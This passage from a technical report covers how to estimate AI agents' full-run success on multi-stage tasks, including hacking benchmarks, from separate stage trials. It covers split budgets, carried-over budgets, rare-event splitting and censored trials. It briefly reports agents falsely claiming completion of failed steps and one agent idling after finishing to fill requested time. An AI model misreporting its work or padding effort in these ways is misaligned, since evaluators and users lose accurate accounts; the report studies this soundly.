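| 3 and 9 | 0.536 |
| 2 and 10 | 0.488 |
| Full run with 12 shared attempts | 0.647 |

The best split is 3 and 9. A fourth attempt at the first stage would raise its success rate by 7.1%, slightly less than the 7.6% that the ninth attempt adds to the second stage. (Both are relative to the rate before the extra attempt.)

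Even this split gives an estimate well below the full-run rate. The first inequality holds for every split that adds up to B, so no such split can give an estimate above that rate. The evaluator has to fix the split in advance, while an agent with a shared budget can use nine attempts on the second stage in one run and eleven in another, depending on how the first stage went.

When success is rare at every stage, giving harder stages more attempts doesn't help. A stage's success rate is then roughly its chance of success per attempt times the number of attempts, so 10% more attempts raises the rate by about 10% whether the chance per attempt is 1% or 0.01%. The best fixed split is therefore equal, even if some stages are much harder than others. With k stages, an equal split still underestimates the success rate under one shared budget by a factor of about kᵏ/k!.

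*ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) applies the equal-gains rule to systems that work in several phases. Its coding system plans a program, breaks the work into parts, writes the code and refines it. Before the system starts, a language model estimates how the quality of each phase would rise with spending. One version of the method multiplies the phase qualities and takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. It then searches for the budget split at which an extra dollar in any phase would add the same amount to the sum.

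On 150 programming problems, this version kept 94.4% of the system's usual score with half the usual spending. Dividing the money equally scored 5 to 6 points lower at the budgets tested. On average, about half of the money went to refining the code. In a three-phase question-answering system, however, equal shares worked about as well as the calculated ones.

With the calculated shares, 20% of the coding budget still went unspent because some phases couldn't use their full allowance. When a language model chose the shares directly, 30% went unspent. A shared budget would leave that money available for other phases, but they might not use it well. Reallocating money partway through a run didn't improve Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's results. Their scores measure the quality of programs and answers, so they don't show how far a chained estimate would be from a full-run success rate.

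In this coding system, the full run has a spending cap for each phase. If a full run ends whenever a stage reaches its cap, stage trials should use the same caps. By contrast, the agent in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) limits tool calls in each segment of work and also counts them across the whole run. When a segment ends, another part of the agent chooses the next subtask, which can be one the agent has already worked on. A segment that reaches its cap has therefore not necessarily failed, and a stage trial that stopped there could miss a later success.

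### Limits in published evaluations

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) set limits for both whole tasks and subtasks. It contains 40 challenges from hacking competitions, where the agent must find a secret string. An agent working on a whole challenge could make up to 15 calls to the model. In the version with subtasks, it answered a series of questions that led towards the secret, with up to five calls and one answer per question.

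The 40 challenges have 171 subtasks, or about 4.3 each. At five calls per subtask, the limits add up to about 21 calls per challenge on average, compared with a budget of 15 for the whole challenge. Neither inequality applies to a typical challenge, because the subtask limits add up to more than the whole budget but each is only a third of it.

If someone multiplied success rates measured under these limits, the direction of the error would depend on the number of subtasks. Suppose each call were an independent attempt with a small chance of completing the current subtask. Counting combinations as before gives:

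| Subtasks | Combinations within 15 calls in total | Combinations within 5 calls each | Chained estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,365 | 625 | too low by a factor of 2.2 |
| 5 | 3,003 | 3,125 | 4% too high |
| 6 | 5,005 | 15,625 | too high by a factor of 3.1 |

An agent often uses several calls to gather information before it can answer, so real calls aren't independent attempts. Still, the calculation shows that the same limits can cause opposite errors on different challenges in one benchmark.

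Zhang and colleagues compared success on whole challenges with success on the final subtask, which asks for the same secret, rather than multiplying the subtask rates. Of eight models, four did better with subtasks, three did worse and one did the same. GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15.0%. Each model had one attempt per challenge, so a difference of 2.5 points is a single challenge and could easily be chance. The subtask version also changed several things at once. Its questions guided the agent, and its limits usually allowed more calls in total but only five on the final step.

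The gap between the two kinds of limit is much wider in later work. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) kept the limit of five calls per subtask and added limits of 200,000 input tokens and 32,000 output tokens. Earlier tests in the same research programme had allowed hundreds of interactions per attempt at a whole challenge. The subtask limits add up to about 21 calls for an average challenge, roughly a tenth of the whole-challenge allowance or less.

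The best model in that comparison passed 56.1% of subtasks. If it passed each of four subtasks at that rate, multiplying the rates would give an estimated success rate of about 10% for the whole task. With the larger allowance and up to three attempts, the strongest models solved more than 80% of a set of 33 challenges. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure the error caused by the limits, because the models, challenges and numbers of attempts also differ. But it shows how misleading the multiplied estimate could be for an attacker with a large budget.

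Mayoral-Vilches chose the small limits because the strongest models did so well on whole challenges that those tests no longer separated them, and because the subtask scores were meant as reproducible minimums. Raising the limits wouldn't necessarily have helped every model. Kolibri-1 used all five calls without giving an answer in 117 of the 171 subtasks, but 22% of its commands exactly repeated the previous one.

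By contrast, AISI gives an agent one token budget for the entire attack on "The Last Ones". If an evaluator split the largest budget, 100 million tokens, equally among the 32 parts, each would get about 3 million. A single part that always needed 10 million would then reduce the chained estimate to zero, however few tokens the others needed.

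## Passing unspent budget on to the next stage, and a test against full runs

Stage trials can share one budget, as the stages of a full run do, if the evaluator carries the leftover budget over from each stage to the next:

1. Run the stage-1 trials with the whole budget B. Each time the agent passes, save its files, systems and message history together with the leftover budget.
2. For each stage-2 trial, draw one of the saved successes at random, restore it, and let the agent continue until it passes stage 2 or has spent the leftover. Save each success with whatever budget now remains.
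3. Do the same for every later stage, then multiply the success rates.

Højmark and colleagues used this procedure in their comparison with full runs, counting the budget in messages.

### Why carry-over reproduces a shared budget

With carry-over, a stage-2 trial succeeds if the first two stages together cost at most B. For three stages, the product of the success rates is

P(T₁ ≤ B) × P(T₁ + T₂ ≤ B, given T₁ ≤ B) × P(T₁ + T₂ + T₃ ≤ B, given T₁ + T₂ ≤ B)

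Multiplying these gives P(T₁ + T₂ + T₃ ≤ B), the chance that a full run succeeds. The evaluator doesn't have to choose any stage limits or know how budget use in one stage is related to budget use in the others.

Carrying unspent budget over to the next stage reproduces the full-run success rate even in the earlier example, where no common stage limit did. In that example, each of three stages uses 1 unit with probability 0.8 or 10 units with probability 0.2, and the full-run success rate with 12 units is 0.896.

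| Stage | Budget at the start of the trial | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 units | 1 |
| 2 | 11 units in 80% of trials, 2 units in 20% | 0.96 |
| 3 | 10 units in two thirds of trials, 1 unit in one third | 0.933 |

The product is 0.896. At stage 2, the only failures are trials that start with 2 units and need 10.

The result still holds when the agent backtracks, as long as the trial allows backtracking and counts it against the leftover budget. Skipping stages invalidates the result, because a full run can then succeed without ever passing through a state that the evaluator would have saved.

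An expert-written prepared state doesn't come with a leftover budget, because the agent didn't do the earlier work. Giving the agent all 12 units at every stage makes the estimate in the example 1. Giving it the average leftover doesn't work either. The average is 9.2 units at the start of stage 2 and 7 at the start of stage 3, so every trial that needs 10 units at either stage fails, and the estimate is 0.64.

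A better method is to draw a leftover at random from the agent's own successful trials and attach it to the expert's state. In the example, this gives the right answer because the amounts of budget used in each stage are independent. It can still go wrong if an agent that finishes early tends to do careless work, since the trial would then combine a hasty attempt's large leftover with the expert's careful preparation. If no trial has passed the earlier stages, the evaluator has no leftovers to draw from and can instead use B minus the least budget those stages could use. Any error this introduces makes the estimate too high.

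### Multilevel splitting

Carry-over is a form of multilevel splitting, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace the idea to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often a computer network will collapse within a day, but almost no simulated days end in a collapse. The engineer chooses intermediate levels, such as 10% and then 20% of connections lost, and copies each simulation that reaches a level. According to *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007), the copies start exactly where the original entered the level and then develop independently.

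In the "fixed effort" version, the engineer runs the same number of simulations at every level and draws their starting points from the simulations that survived the previous level. Højmark's team did this with agents. If no simulation survives a level, the estimate is zero.

When the event has a deadline, each copy inherits the elapsed time as part of its state. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) applies splitting to a system that must reach a target before time T, and each checkpoint stores everything the simulator needs to restart. If every copy started again from time zero, it could use all of T at each level, and the estimate would be too high for the same reason as when each stage has a limit of B.

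Tracking the remaining time can also save work. In *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026) stop simulations early once they can no longer reach the target in the time left. An evaluator can do the same with agents. If a saved success has two messages left and the next stage takes at least three, the evaluator can record a failure without running the trial. But that saved success has to remain among those the evaluator samples from when it starts the next stage. If a fifth of the saved successes had too little budget left and the evaluator discarded them, the next stage's measured success rate would be 1.25 times its correct value.

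Some versions of splitting need more care with agents. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) compares fixed effort with RESTART, in which a copy ends as soon as it falls below the level at which it was created. An evaluator who added that rule to ordinary stage trials would stop every agent that took a server down to rebuild it, and would count runs that might have recovered as failures.

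### When few trials pass an early stage

If only a few trials pass stage 1, every stage-2 trial starts from one of the few states those trials reached. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, but a single estimate can be far off.

Suppose 7% of stage-1 trials pass. One in eight of those passes is sound, meaning that stage 2 always succeeds from it, and stage 2 never succeeds from the others. The true full-run rate is 0.07 × 1/8, or about 0.9%. An evaluator runs 100 stage-1 trials and saves seven successes. There is a 39% chance that none of the seven is sound, in which case the estimate is zero however many stage-2 trials the evaluator runs. There is also a 39% chance that exactly one is sound, which gives an estimate of about 1%. In the remaining 21% of cases, the estimate is about 2% or more.

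A formula shows how much the reuse adds. Let N be the number of trials per stage, p the success rate at stage 1, and q the average success rate at stage 2 over the states that pass stage 1. Let v be the variance of the stage-2 success rate from one such state to another. The variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true rate, is about

(1 − p)/(Np) + (1 − q)/(Nq) + v/(Npq²)

The first two terms are the ordinary random error of the two stages, and the third comes from reusing saved states. In the example, the three terms are 0.13, 0.07 and 1.0. Leaving out the third would give a typical error of 45% of the true rate instead of about 110%. Np is the expected number of saved successes, so only more stage-1 successes can reduce the third term.

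Other uses of splitting avoid this by varying the copies. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that copies the survivors at each level, then changes the duplicates at random while keeping them above that level. An evaluator could do something similar by rewinding each copied trial to, say, its tenth step and letting the agent finish stage 1 again. If the new version passed, it would replace the old one. Each copy would then require rerunning part of stage 1, and any fault from the first ten steps would remain in every copy.

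A hundred stage-2 trials from seven saved states are not all independent, whatever method the evaluator uses. Repeating the whole procedure several times, starting with new stage-1 trials each time, estimates the random error more accurately.

### The comparison with full runs

Højmark and colleagues tested the procedure on ten tasks, each with two to eight stages. The agent worked in a terminal, ran Python code and solved logic and mathematics problems. They used GPT-4o for six tasks and GPT-3.5 for the other four.

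For each task, they did 100 full runs, with the limit of 30 messages, and 100 trials of every stage. They saved the text of each stage trial and the number of messages left, and drew the starting point for each trial of a later stage from the successes at the previous stage. In both conditions, the same instructions told the agent to submit its intermediate answers at set points. A stage trial ended when the agent submitted its answer for that stage.

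They graded the full runs by the two rules described earlier: strict grading, which requires every intermediate answer to be correct and in order, and final-answer grading. Three of the ten tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Chained estimate | Upper end of its 97.5% interval | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script (change a program, run it, change it again) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
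| Freon volume (calculate amounts of a refrigerant) | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double (submit 1, then 2, then 4 and so on) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

The estimate's interval missed the strict rate only on agent script. Under final-answer grading, the interval was too low on seven tasks, but two of those misses were narrow. The measured rates were 25% and 76%, and the interval's upper limits were 23.2% and 75.3%. A rate measured from 100 full runs has a standard error of about 4 points at these levels, so both misses could easily be due to chance.

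The agreement under strict grading is encouraging but not very precise. The estimate was below the strict full-run rate on eight of the ten tasks, by 1 to 7 points. If the estimates were unbiased, eight or more of the ten would still fall on the same side about 11% of the time.

The experiment also doesn't show how much carry-over contributed to the agreement. It included no comparison in which the agent got a fresh 30 messages at every stage, and the researchers don't report how many runs used up their messages. If few did, fresh limits would have given almost the same estimates.

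#### The task with seven saved successes

On Agent script, the task described earlier, only seven of 100 first-stage trials passed. The estimated overall success rate was 0.1% when the second stage started from the agent's own poor solutions and 4.3% when it started from an expert's. Dividing both figures by the 7% first-stage pass rate gives a second-stage success rate of roughly 1% from the agent's solutions and 60% from the expert's.

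The full runs can't rule out either estimate. The first was a tenth of the observed rate of 1% and the second about four times that rate, but the observed rate comes from a single success in 100 runs. A true rate of 0.1% would produce at least one success in 100 runs about 10% of the time, and a true rate of 4.3% would produce at most one about 7% of the time. The only miss under strict grading may therefore be due to chance.

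Newer models are also sensitive to their starting state. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five agents software tasks that another agent had already attempted and declared complete, although some hidden tests still failed. On DeepSWE, a set of feature requests for existing software, the inherited work typically passed 98.4% of the tests. The five agents' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started the same tasks from scratch. In most failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning.

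Li's team deliberately chose faulty work and didn't show the agents how it had been produced, so the drop should be smaller for an agent that continues from its own saved success. Still, an evaluator with only seven saved states shouldn't assume that another agent's work is a safe substitute for the missing ones.

### Why final-answer grading gave higher success rates

Across the ten tasks, 582 of the 1,000 full runs ended with the right final answer. Of those, 461 also met the strict rule, while the other 121 did not submit every intermediate answer correctly and in order. Three tasks accounted for 88 of the 121: freon volume, the scavenger hunt, and a data-analysis task about food sales.

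Some of these 121 runs were probably recoveries, in which the agent made a mistake and corrected it later, since a wrong submission ended a stage trial but not a full run. But a run could also fail the strict rule for other reasons. The agent might skip a stage it didn't need, or do the stages in a different order. It might also guess. One intermediate problem had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier stages could still get it right one time in 12. On the marathon task, the model worked in marathons per hour where the researchers had expected kilometres per hour. Models also sometimes solved a stage but failed to submit the result. The published success rates combine all of these, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to recovery.

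A third grading rule could separate them. It would count a full run as a success if the final answer was right and the agent had, at some point, obtained the correct result for every stage in order, even if it had submitted a wrong answer first. The grader would have to check the agent's work as well as its submissions. Runs that passed this rule but failed the strict one would be those where the agent corrected a mistake or never submitted a correct result it had obtained, and graders could tell these apart from the record of the run. Runs that reached the right final answer but failed the new rule would be those where the agent skipped a stage, guessed or took another route.

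On freon volume, 33 runs succeeded only under final-answer grading. Suppose that 20 of them had corrected a wrong submission and 13 had never obtained the intermediate result. The third rule would then give a success rate of 78%. An evaluator could capture those 20 percentage points by letting the agent resubmit during a stage trial and counting the extra messages against its leftover budget. The other 13 would require different milestones or full runs. Anyone who still has the transcripts could apply the third rule without running the agents again.

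Another approach is to let the agent continue after it has failed a stage. For two stages, the full-run success rate is

P(pass 1) × P(finish, given 1 passed) + P(fail 1) × P(finish, given 1 failed)

A chained estimate contains only the first product. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) tested whether rates of both kinds, measured separately for two successive operations, predict the combined result. In the first operation, a small language model revised its answer to a mathematics problem after seeing another model's solution. In the second, a third model checked and corrected the revised answer. Reitich measured the rates on two sets of 600 problems and used them to predict success on a third set.

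With one set of rates for all problems, the prediction was about 12 points too high for systems of equations and 11 points too high for the most complex arithmetic. With separate rates for each type of problem, the errors fell to 2 and 6 points. The test used single calls to small models, so the method might do worse with agents, because their states differ in many more ways than whether a stage passed or failed.

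### Evidence from newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, and tasks that fit into 30 messages are short. More recent studies have measured parts of the same gap, but those described here do not compare a chained estimate with full runs.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the third grading rule. Ten coding agents each attempted 73 tasks. In each task, the agent built a software feature and extended it over two to ten stages. Hidden tests checked every stage, and another set checked the whole feature at the end. The agents never learned the results and always continued from their own code.

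Of the 730 runs, 525 failed at least one stage, and only 14 of those passed the final check. The published figures imply that about 194 runs (26.6%) passed every stage and the final check, while 208 (28.5%) passed the final check regardless of what had happened before. The gap is about 2 points, compared with 12 in the 2024 experiment. Since the final tests covered the whole feature, an agent could hardly pass them by skipping a stage or guessing, so the 14 runs were probably late repairs. (The two sets of tests weren't identical, which could explain some of them.)

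Late repairs were rare mainly because the agents missed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

Where errors are easier to see, recovery seems to matter much more. *Imaging-101* (2026) tested coding agents on problems in scientific imaging, with separate tests of the agent's plan and of its individual program modules. In its breakdown of full runs, the agent succeeded on 17 of 57 tasks. It had passed both separate tests on only five of those 17, so an estimate that required both passes would have missed the other 12. In eight of those 12, the plan was sound but the modules had failed. During a full run, the agent could see error messages and poor reconstructions and correct its code over several rounds. Breaking into a computer system often gives similar feedback, for instance when a password doesn't work,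 so the small gap in *FeatureArc* may be a poor guide to cyberattacks.

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested agents on 69 longer programming tasks of 5 to 15 steps, each with its own limit of two to four hours. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Multiplying a pass rate averaged over both kinds of step would therefore give a badly misleading estimate of success on full runs. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of all steps. Multiplying that rate by itself over the average task length of about 8.3 steps gives an estimate of about 1%, but the model completed 18.5% of full runs. This is partly because some tasks were much easier than others.

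The agents in that study would have had little use for carried-over time unless someone had told them to keep working. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of their time limit, and for six of the nine models, the typical failed step left more than an hour unused.

Zeng and colleagues list as future work a comparison in which each step starts from a reference solution. Testing the carry-over of unspent budget as well would require starting stage trials from the agents' own saved successes, once with the leftover budget and once with a fresh limit. It would also require enough full runs under one shared budget to distinguish between the two estimates.

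## What a trial stopped by its limit does and does not show

Suppose a stage trial has a limit of 3 million tokens and ends without reaching its milestone. The agent may have spent all 3 million. It may have stopped after 1 million because it gave up or wrongly believed it had finished. Or it may have deleted a file it needed to complete the stage. Evaluators often score all of these as failures, but they support different conclusions about what a larger budget would do.

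A trial ended by the limit is a cut-off trial. Completion would have taken more than 3 million tokens, and nobody knows how many more. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. The same thing happens when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive.

An agent that gave up after 1 million tokens would have gained nothing from a higher limit, because it didn't reach the one it had. If it works unattended, the number of tokens it needs to complete the stage is infinite. If the relevant attacker would tell it to continue, the evaluator has to do the same during the trial. If the agent has made the stage impossible, the number is infinite whatever anyone tells it, unless it can restart or go back to an earlier stage.

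### How often the limit is the reason

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) records why 852 runs failed when agents had to work out what a compiled program does and find a secret string. Half of the failed runs reached their spending limit, 19% reached a cap on planning rounds, and in 25% the agent gave up. The rest ended in errors or timeouts. The reasons differed greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the spending limit in 95% of its failures, while a coding version of GPT-5 gave up in 98% of its own. A larger budget might have helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could hardly have helped the GPT-5 model.

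Reaching the limit doesn't show that the agent was close to succeeding. Benkraouda's team took 28 challenges on which Claude Opus 4.7 had used up its $3 budget and ran them again with $5. The agent solved four (14%). These were new attempts, so some might also have succeeded with $3.

In other tests the limit hardly affects the score. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro hard questions to research on the web. With a limit of 50 searches, it answered 12.4% of the questions correctly and reached the limit on only 0.8%. Doubling the limit raised its score to 12.6%.

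Agents that stop early often report success. In the long programming tasks that Zeng and colleagues tested, the agent claimed completion and named no problem in 52% of its final reports on failed steps. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway. Stopping is also weak evidence that more work would have been useless. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that agents tended to stop just after submitting work, and that recent improvement didn't predict stopping once the analysis accounted for the time since the last submission. On one benchmark, the last submission before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for other submissions in the same runs.

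An agent's judgment that a stage is impossible is also unreliable. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, replayed recorded runs to five models and asked them at every turn how much more budget they needed, or whether the task had become impossible. On runs that later failed, the models still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was used. Ending each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens that failed runs used, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points, because some runs judged impossible went on to succeed. Better evidence comes from the environment, such as a proof that no sequence of actions can restore a deleted file.

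The evaluator needs a fixed rule for labelling why each trial ended. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) assigns each run exactly one reason, based on its logs. The reasons include a submitted answer, a reply without any action, a loop of repeated actions, and a server fault, and each resource limit has its own label. If a server fault unrelated to the agent's work stops a trial after 1 million tokens, the evaluator can treat the trial as cut off at that point.

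A trial labeled as stopped by its limit should be reported with the amount it actually used, which can be well below the limit. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, blocked any call that might take an agent past its cap. With a cap of 1,532 tokens, runs used about 630 on average, even though the cap ended 253 of the 544 runs. A trial cut off this way shows only that the agent needed more tokens to finish than it had used.

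### From completion costs to full-run success

If the evaluator records the completion cost of every successful trial, one set of trials gives the success rate at every limit up to the one used. Call this cumulative success curve F(t), the share of trials that finish within t tokens. Suppose two stages have these curves:

| Tokens spent (millions) | Stage 1 finished | Stage 2 finished |
|---|---|---|
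| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Stage 1 therefore costs 1, 2 or 3 million tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and stage 2 costs each of these amounts with probability 0.2. The full-run budget B is 4 million. If stage 1 costs 1 million, the agent has 3 million left and finishes stage 2 with probability 0.6. If stage 1 costs 2 million, that probability is 0.4, and if it costs 3 million, 0.2. The chance of completing the full run is

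0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.34

This calculation is called a convolution. In general,

P(T₁ + T₂ ≤ B) = Σ P(T₁ = t) × F₂(B − t)

where the sum runs over every possible cost t of stage 1. For a third stage, the evaluator works out the distribution of T₁ + T₂ and combines it with F₃ in the same way. The formula assumes that the cost of stage 2 doesn't depend on the cost of stage 1. If it does, the evaluator needs a separate stage-2 curve for each stage-1 cost.

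Multiplying the success rates would give 0.24 with limits of 2 million per stage, which is too low, and 0.42 with limits of 3 million, which is too high, as the two inequalities for separate limits require. The convolution doesn't require choosing between these limits. With the same curves, it gives 0.08 for a full-run budget of 2 million and 0.20 for 3 million.

Trials that stop at 3 million are long enough for B = 4 million, because each stage uses at least 1 million, so neither can use more than 3 million in a successful run. For B = 5 million, the trials show only that the answer is somewhere from 0.40 to 0.62.

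Now suppose the evaluator had stopped every trial at 2 million. The data would show that the full run succeeds with probability at least 0.24, but 40% of stage-1 trials and 60% of stage-2 trials would be cut off. If none of those could finish at 3 million, the answer would be 0.24. If all of them could, it would be

0.24 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.56

The second term covers runs in which stage 1 uses 3 million and stage 2 uses 1 million, and the third covers the reverse. More trials with the same limit would not narrow this range, but evidence that a stage had become impossible would. If the evaluator could prove this for half of the trials cut off in stage 2, the upper end would fall to 0.44.

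### Trials with different limits

Evaluators sometimes have trials with different limits, for instance because they raised the limit halfway through a project. The Kaplan-Meier estimator combines these trials. At each level of budget use, it calculates what share of the trials still running finish at that point.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 trials of stage 2, half with a limit of 1 million tokens and half with a limit of 3 million.

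| Cost (millions) | Trials still running | Finish at this cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 1/3 |

The limit stops 40 of the 80 trials that haven't finished by 1 million. The chance of not finishing by 3 million is 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.4, so the estimated success rate is 60%, which is correct. Counting the 40 stopped trials as failures would give 40%, and leaving them out would give 67%.

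Why each trial ended matters. Suppose all 100 trials had a limit of 3 million, and those 40 ended after 1 million because the agent gave up. The table would look the same, but the success rate of an unattended agent would be 40%. The estimate would still be 60%, because it is calculated as if the agents that stopped would have finished as often as the others. If someone had told them to continue, the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

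*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses Kaplan-Meier curves for the step at which an agent chooses to end an episode, and treats a run as cut off if it reaches step 20 before the agent does so. An evaluator could use the same method to plot a separate curve for giving up, which would show whether agents tend to give up early or late in a stage.

The estimator also assumes that a trial's limit is unrelated to how much budget the trial would need. An evaluator who stops trials that look hopeless violates this assumption, because the remaining trials are better than average and the estimate is too high. The method in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses the task and earlier results to set how long each task runs, so it applies a correction to the runs it stops.

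### Limits that depend on earlier stages

Carrying the leftover budget into stage 2 can violate the same assumption. The limit for stage 2 is then B minus the amount used in stage 1, so a hard target that uses much of the budget in stage 1 leaves little for stage 2. If that target also needs a lot of budget in stage 2, the trials that need the most there have the lowest limits.

Suppose the budget B is 4 million. On half of the targets, stage 1 uses 1 million and stage 2 uses 1 or 2 million with equal probability. On the other half, the hard targets, stage 1 uses 3 million and stage 2 needs 5 million. Out of 100 stage-2 trials, 25 finish at 1 million, the 50 on hard targets run out of budget at that point, and the remaining 25 finish at 2 million. The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates that every stage-2 trial would finish within 2 million, although only half would. Putting this curve into the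 convolution gives a full-run success rate of 0.625, but the true rate is 0.5.

The product of the carried-over success rates is still correct, since every stage-1 trial passes and half of the stage-2 trials do. The evaluator can also use the total usage across both stages, because every trial has the same total limit of 4 million. From these totals, the success rate is 25% for a full-run budget of 2 million and 50% for 3 million. Only the separate curve for stage 2 is wrong, but the evaluator needs it to predict success rates for budgets above 4 million.

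Medical statisticians have the same problem with "gap times", such as the times from operation to relapse and from relapse to death. *Nonparametric Estimation of Successive Duration Times under Dependent Censoring* notes that standard methods, including Kaplan-Meier, assume the limit is independent of the durations. Lin, Sun and Ying (1999), in *Nonparametric estimation of the gap time distributions for serial events*, give an estimator for the joint distribution of several gap times.

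Weighting is one way to correct the error. Suppose the evaluator randomly gives each of 100 runs a total budget of 4 or 8 million tokens. On a hard target, only a run with 8 million has enough left after stage 1 to show that stage 2 takes more than 2 million. About 25 runs show this, and the evaluator counts each one twice to make up for a run with 4 million that couldn't. That makes about 50 out of 100, so the estimated share of stage-2 trials that finish within 2 million is about 50%, which is correct. Weighting can't help if every run had 4 million, because then no run on a hard target had enough left to show that stage 2 takes more than 2 million.

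Alternatively, the evaluator can let stage-2 trials continue past the budget left over from stage 1 and record how much of the budget stage 1 used in each case. This gives a separate stage-2 curve for each amount used in stage 1.

### When the agent knows how much it has left

The estimate of 0.34 uses trials with a limit of 3 million tokens to predict what the agent would do with 1 or 2 million left. This is safe if the agent isn't told its limit, because the first million tokens of a long trial are then no different from a trial that stops at 1 million. But an agent that is shown its remaining budget may work differently when little is left.

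Liu's team showed agents their used and remaining tool calls after every call. On 500 real software issues, this had a large effect on Gemini 3 Flash:

| Limit on tool calls | Issues resolved without the display | Issues resolved with the display |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

With a limit of 50, the agent made about 46 calls on average in both conditions, so it used them better when it could see the count. An evaluator who measured a success curve without the display would underestimate the success rate of an agent that has it. For a task with four such stages and 50 calls each, multiplying the stage success rates would give 1.8% instead of 9.4%. Liu and colleagues also gave the agent advice on using its tools at different budget levels, so some of the gain may come from that advice.

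Nabi and colleagues isolated the effect of telling a model about its cap. They gave an open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, short programs to repair and capped it at about two attempts. It repaired 53.5% when the prompt didn't mention the cap and 57.9% when it did, but 60.7% when the prompt contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Compared with the irrelevant sentence, stating the cap changed the success rate by −2.8 points (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7). A countdown at every turn didn't help either.

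This result may not carry over to long tasks, since an agent with two attempts has little to plan. Liu's gain of 18.6 points is also much larger than the 7.2 points that the irrelevant sentence added. But an evaluator should use the same wording in stage trials as in full runs, because the experiment shows that even a sentence with no useful content can change the success rate.

An agent's success under a limit also depends on whether the limit is in time or turns, and on when the agent is told how much is left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiated a job contract within four to six minutes of simulated speaking time. They reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when they also saw the remaining time at every turn.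 When the limit was on turns instead, they reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations. An agent can count turns from the conversation, but it has to be told how much time has passed.

Agents may also stretch their work to fill the time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on each task for a set period. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Claude Fable 5.1 worked 1.9 times longer, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.0 times and GPT-6 Astra 12.1 times. For nearly two thirds of the tasks, the score was the same for the shortest and longest requested times. In 14 of 158 GPT-6 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up.

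These were requests to use the whole period, not warnings about a limit, so they probably exaggerate the effect of just stating a budget. Even so, an evaluator should count the resources an agent uses until it reaches the milestone, not until it ends its session. Otherwise, an agent that finishes in ten minutes and sleeps for fifty would appear to need an hour.

#### What the prompt should state

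If the agent wouldn't know its budget in a full run, it shouldn't be told of one in the stage trials either. A single set of trials with a high limit is then enough.

If the evaluator tells the agent its budget in the full run, it should give the agent the same information in each stage trial, even if that budget differs from the stage limit. In the two-stage example, the evaluator can stop stage-1 trials at 3 million tokens but should tell the agent that 4 million remain for both stages. If stage 1 used 1 million, the prompt for stage 2 should state that 3 of the 4 million remain.

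The software in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) sends an agent one notice to wrap up and allows no tool calls after it. In a stage trial, the agent should get such a notice when the full-run budget is nearly gone, even if the stage limit is lower.

When the agent knows its budget, the evaluator can't rely on a single success curve and needs stage-2 trials for each amount that might be left. Suppose the agent works faster under pressure and finishes stage 2 with probability 0.5 when it knows that 2 million tokens remain, and 0.3 when it knows that 1 million remain. The full-run success rate is then 0.37 instead of 0.34, and an evaluator who always told the agent that 3 million remained would miss the difference. To support an inability argument, the evaluator should test agents both with and without budget information, since an attacker can choose whichever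 works better.

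## Longer trials or more trials: dividing the evaluator's budget

With a billion tokens for testing, an evaluator can run about 1,000 trials of a million tokens each or 20 of 50 million. Short trials miss late successes and so make the estimate too low, but running only a few long trials leaves a large random error.

McFadyen and colleagues favored long runs and usually did only five per task under each condition. That is reasonable for an average over a hundred tasks, but five runs give little information about a single stage. An agent that passes a stage 45% of the time would fail it in all five runs about 5% of the time.

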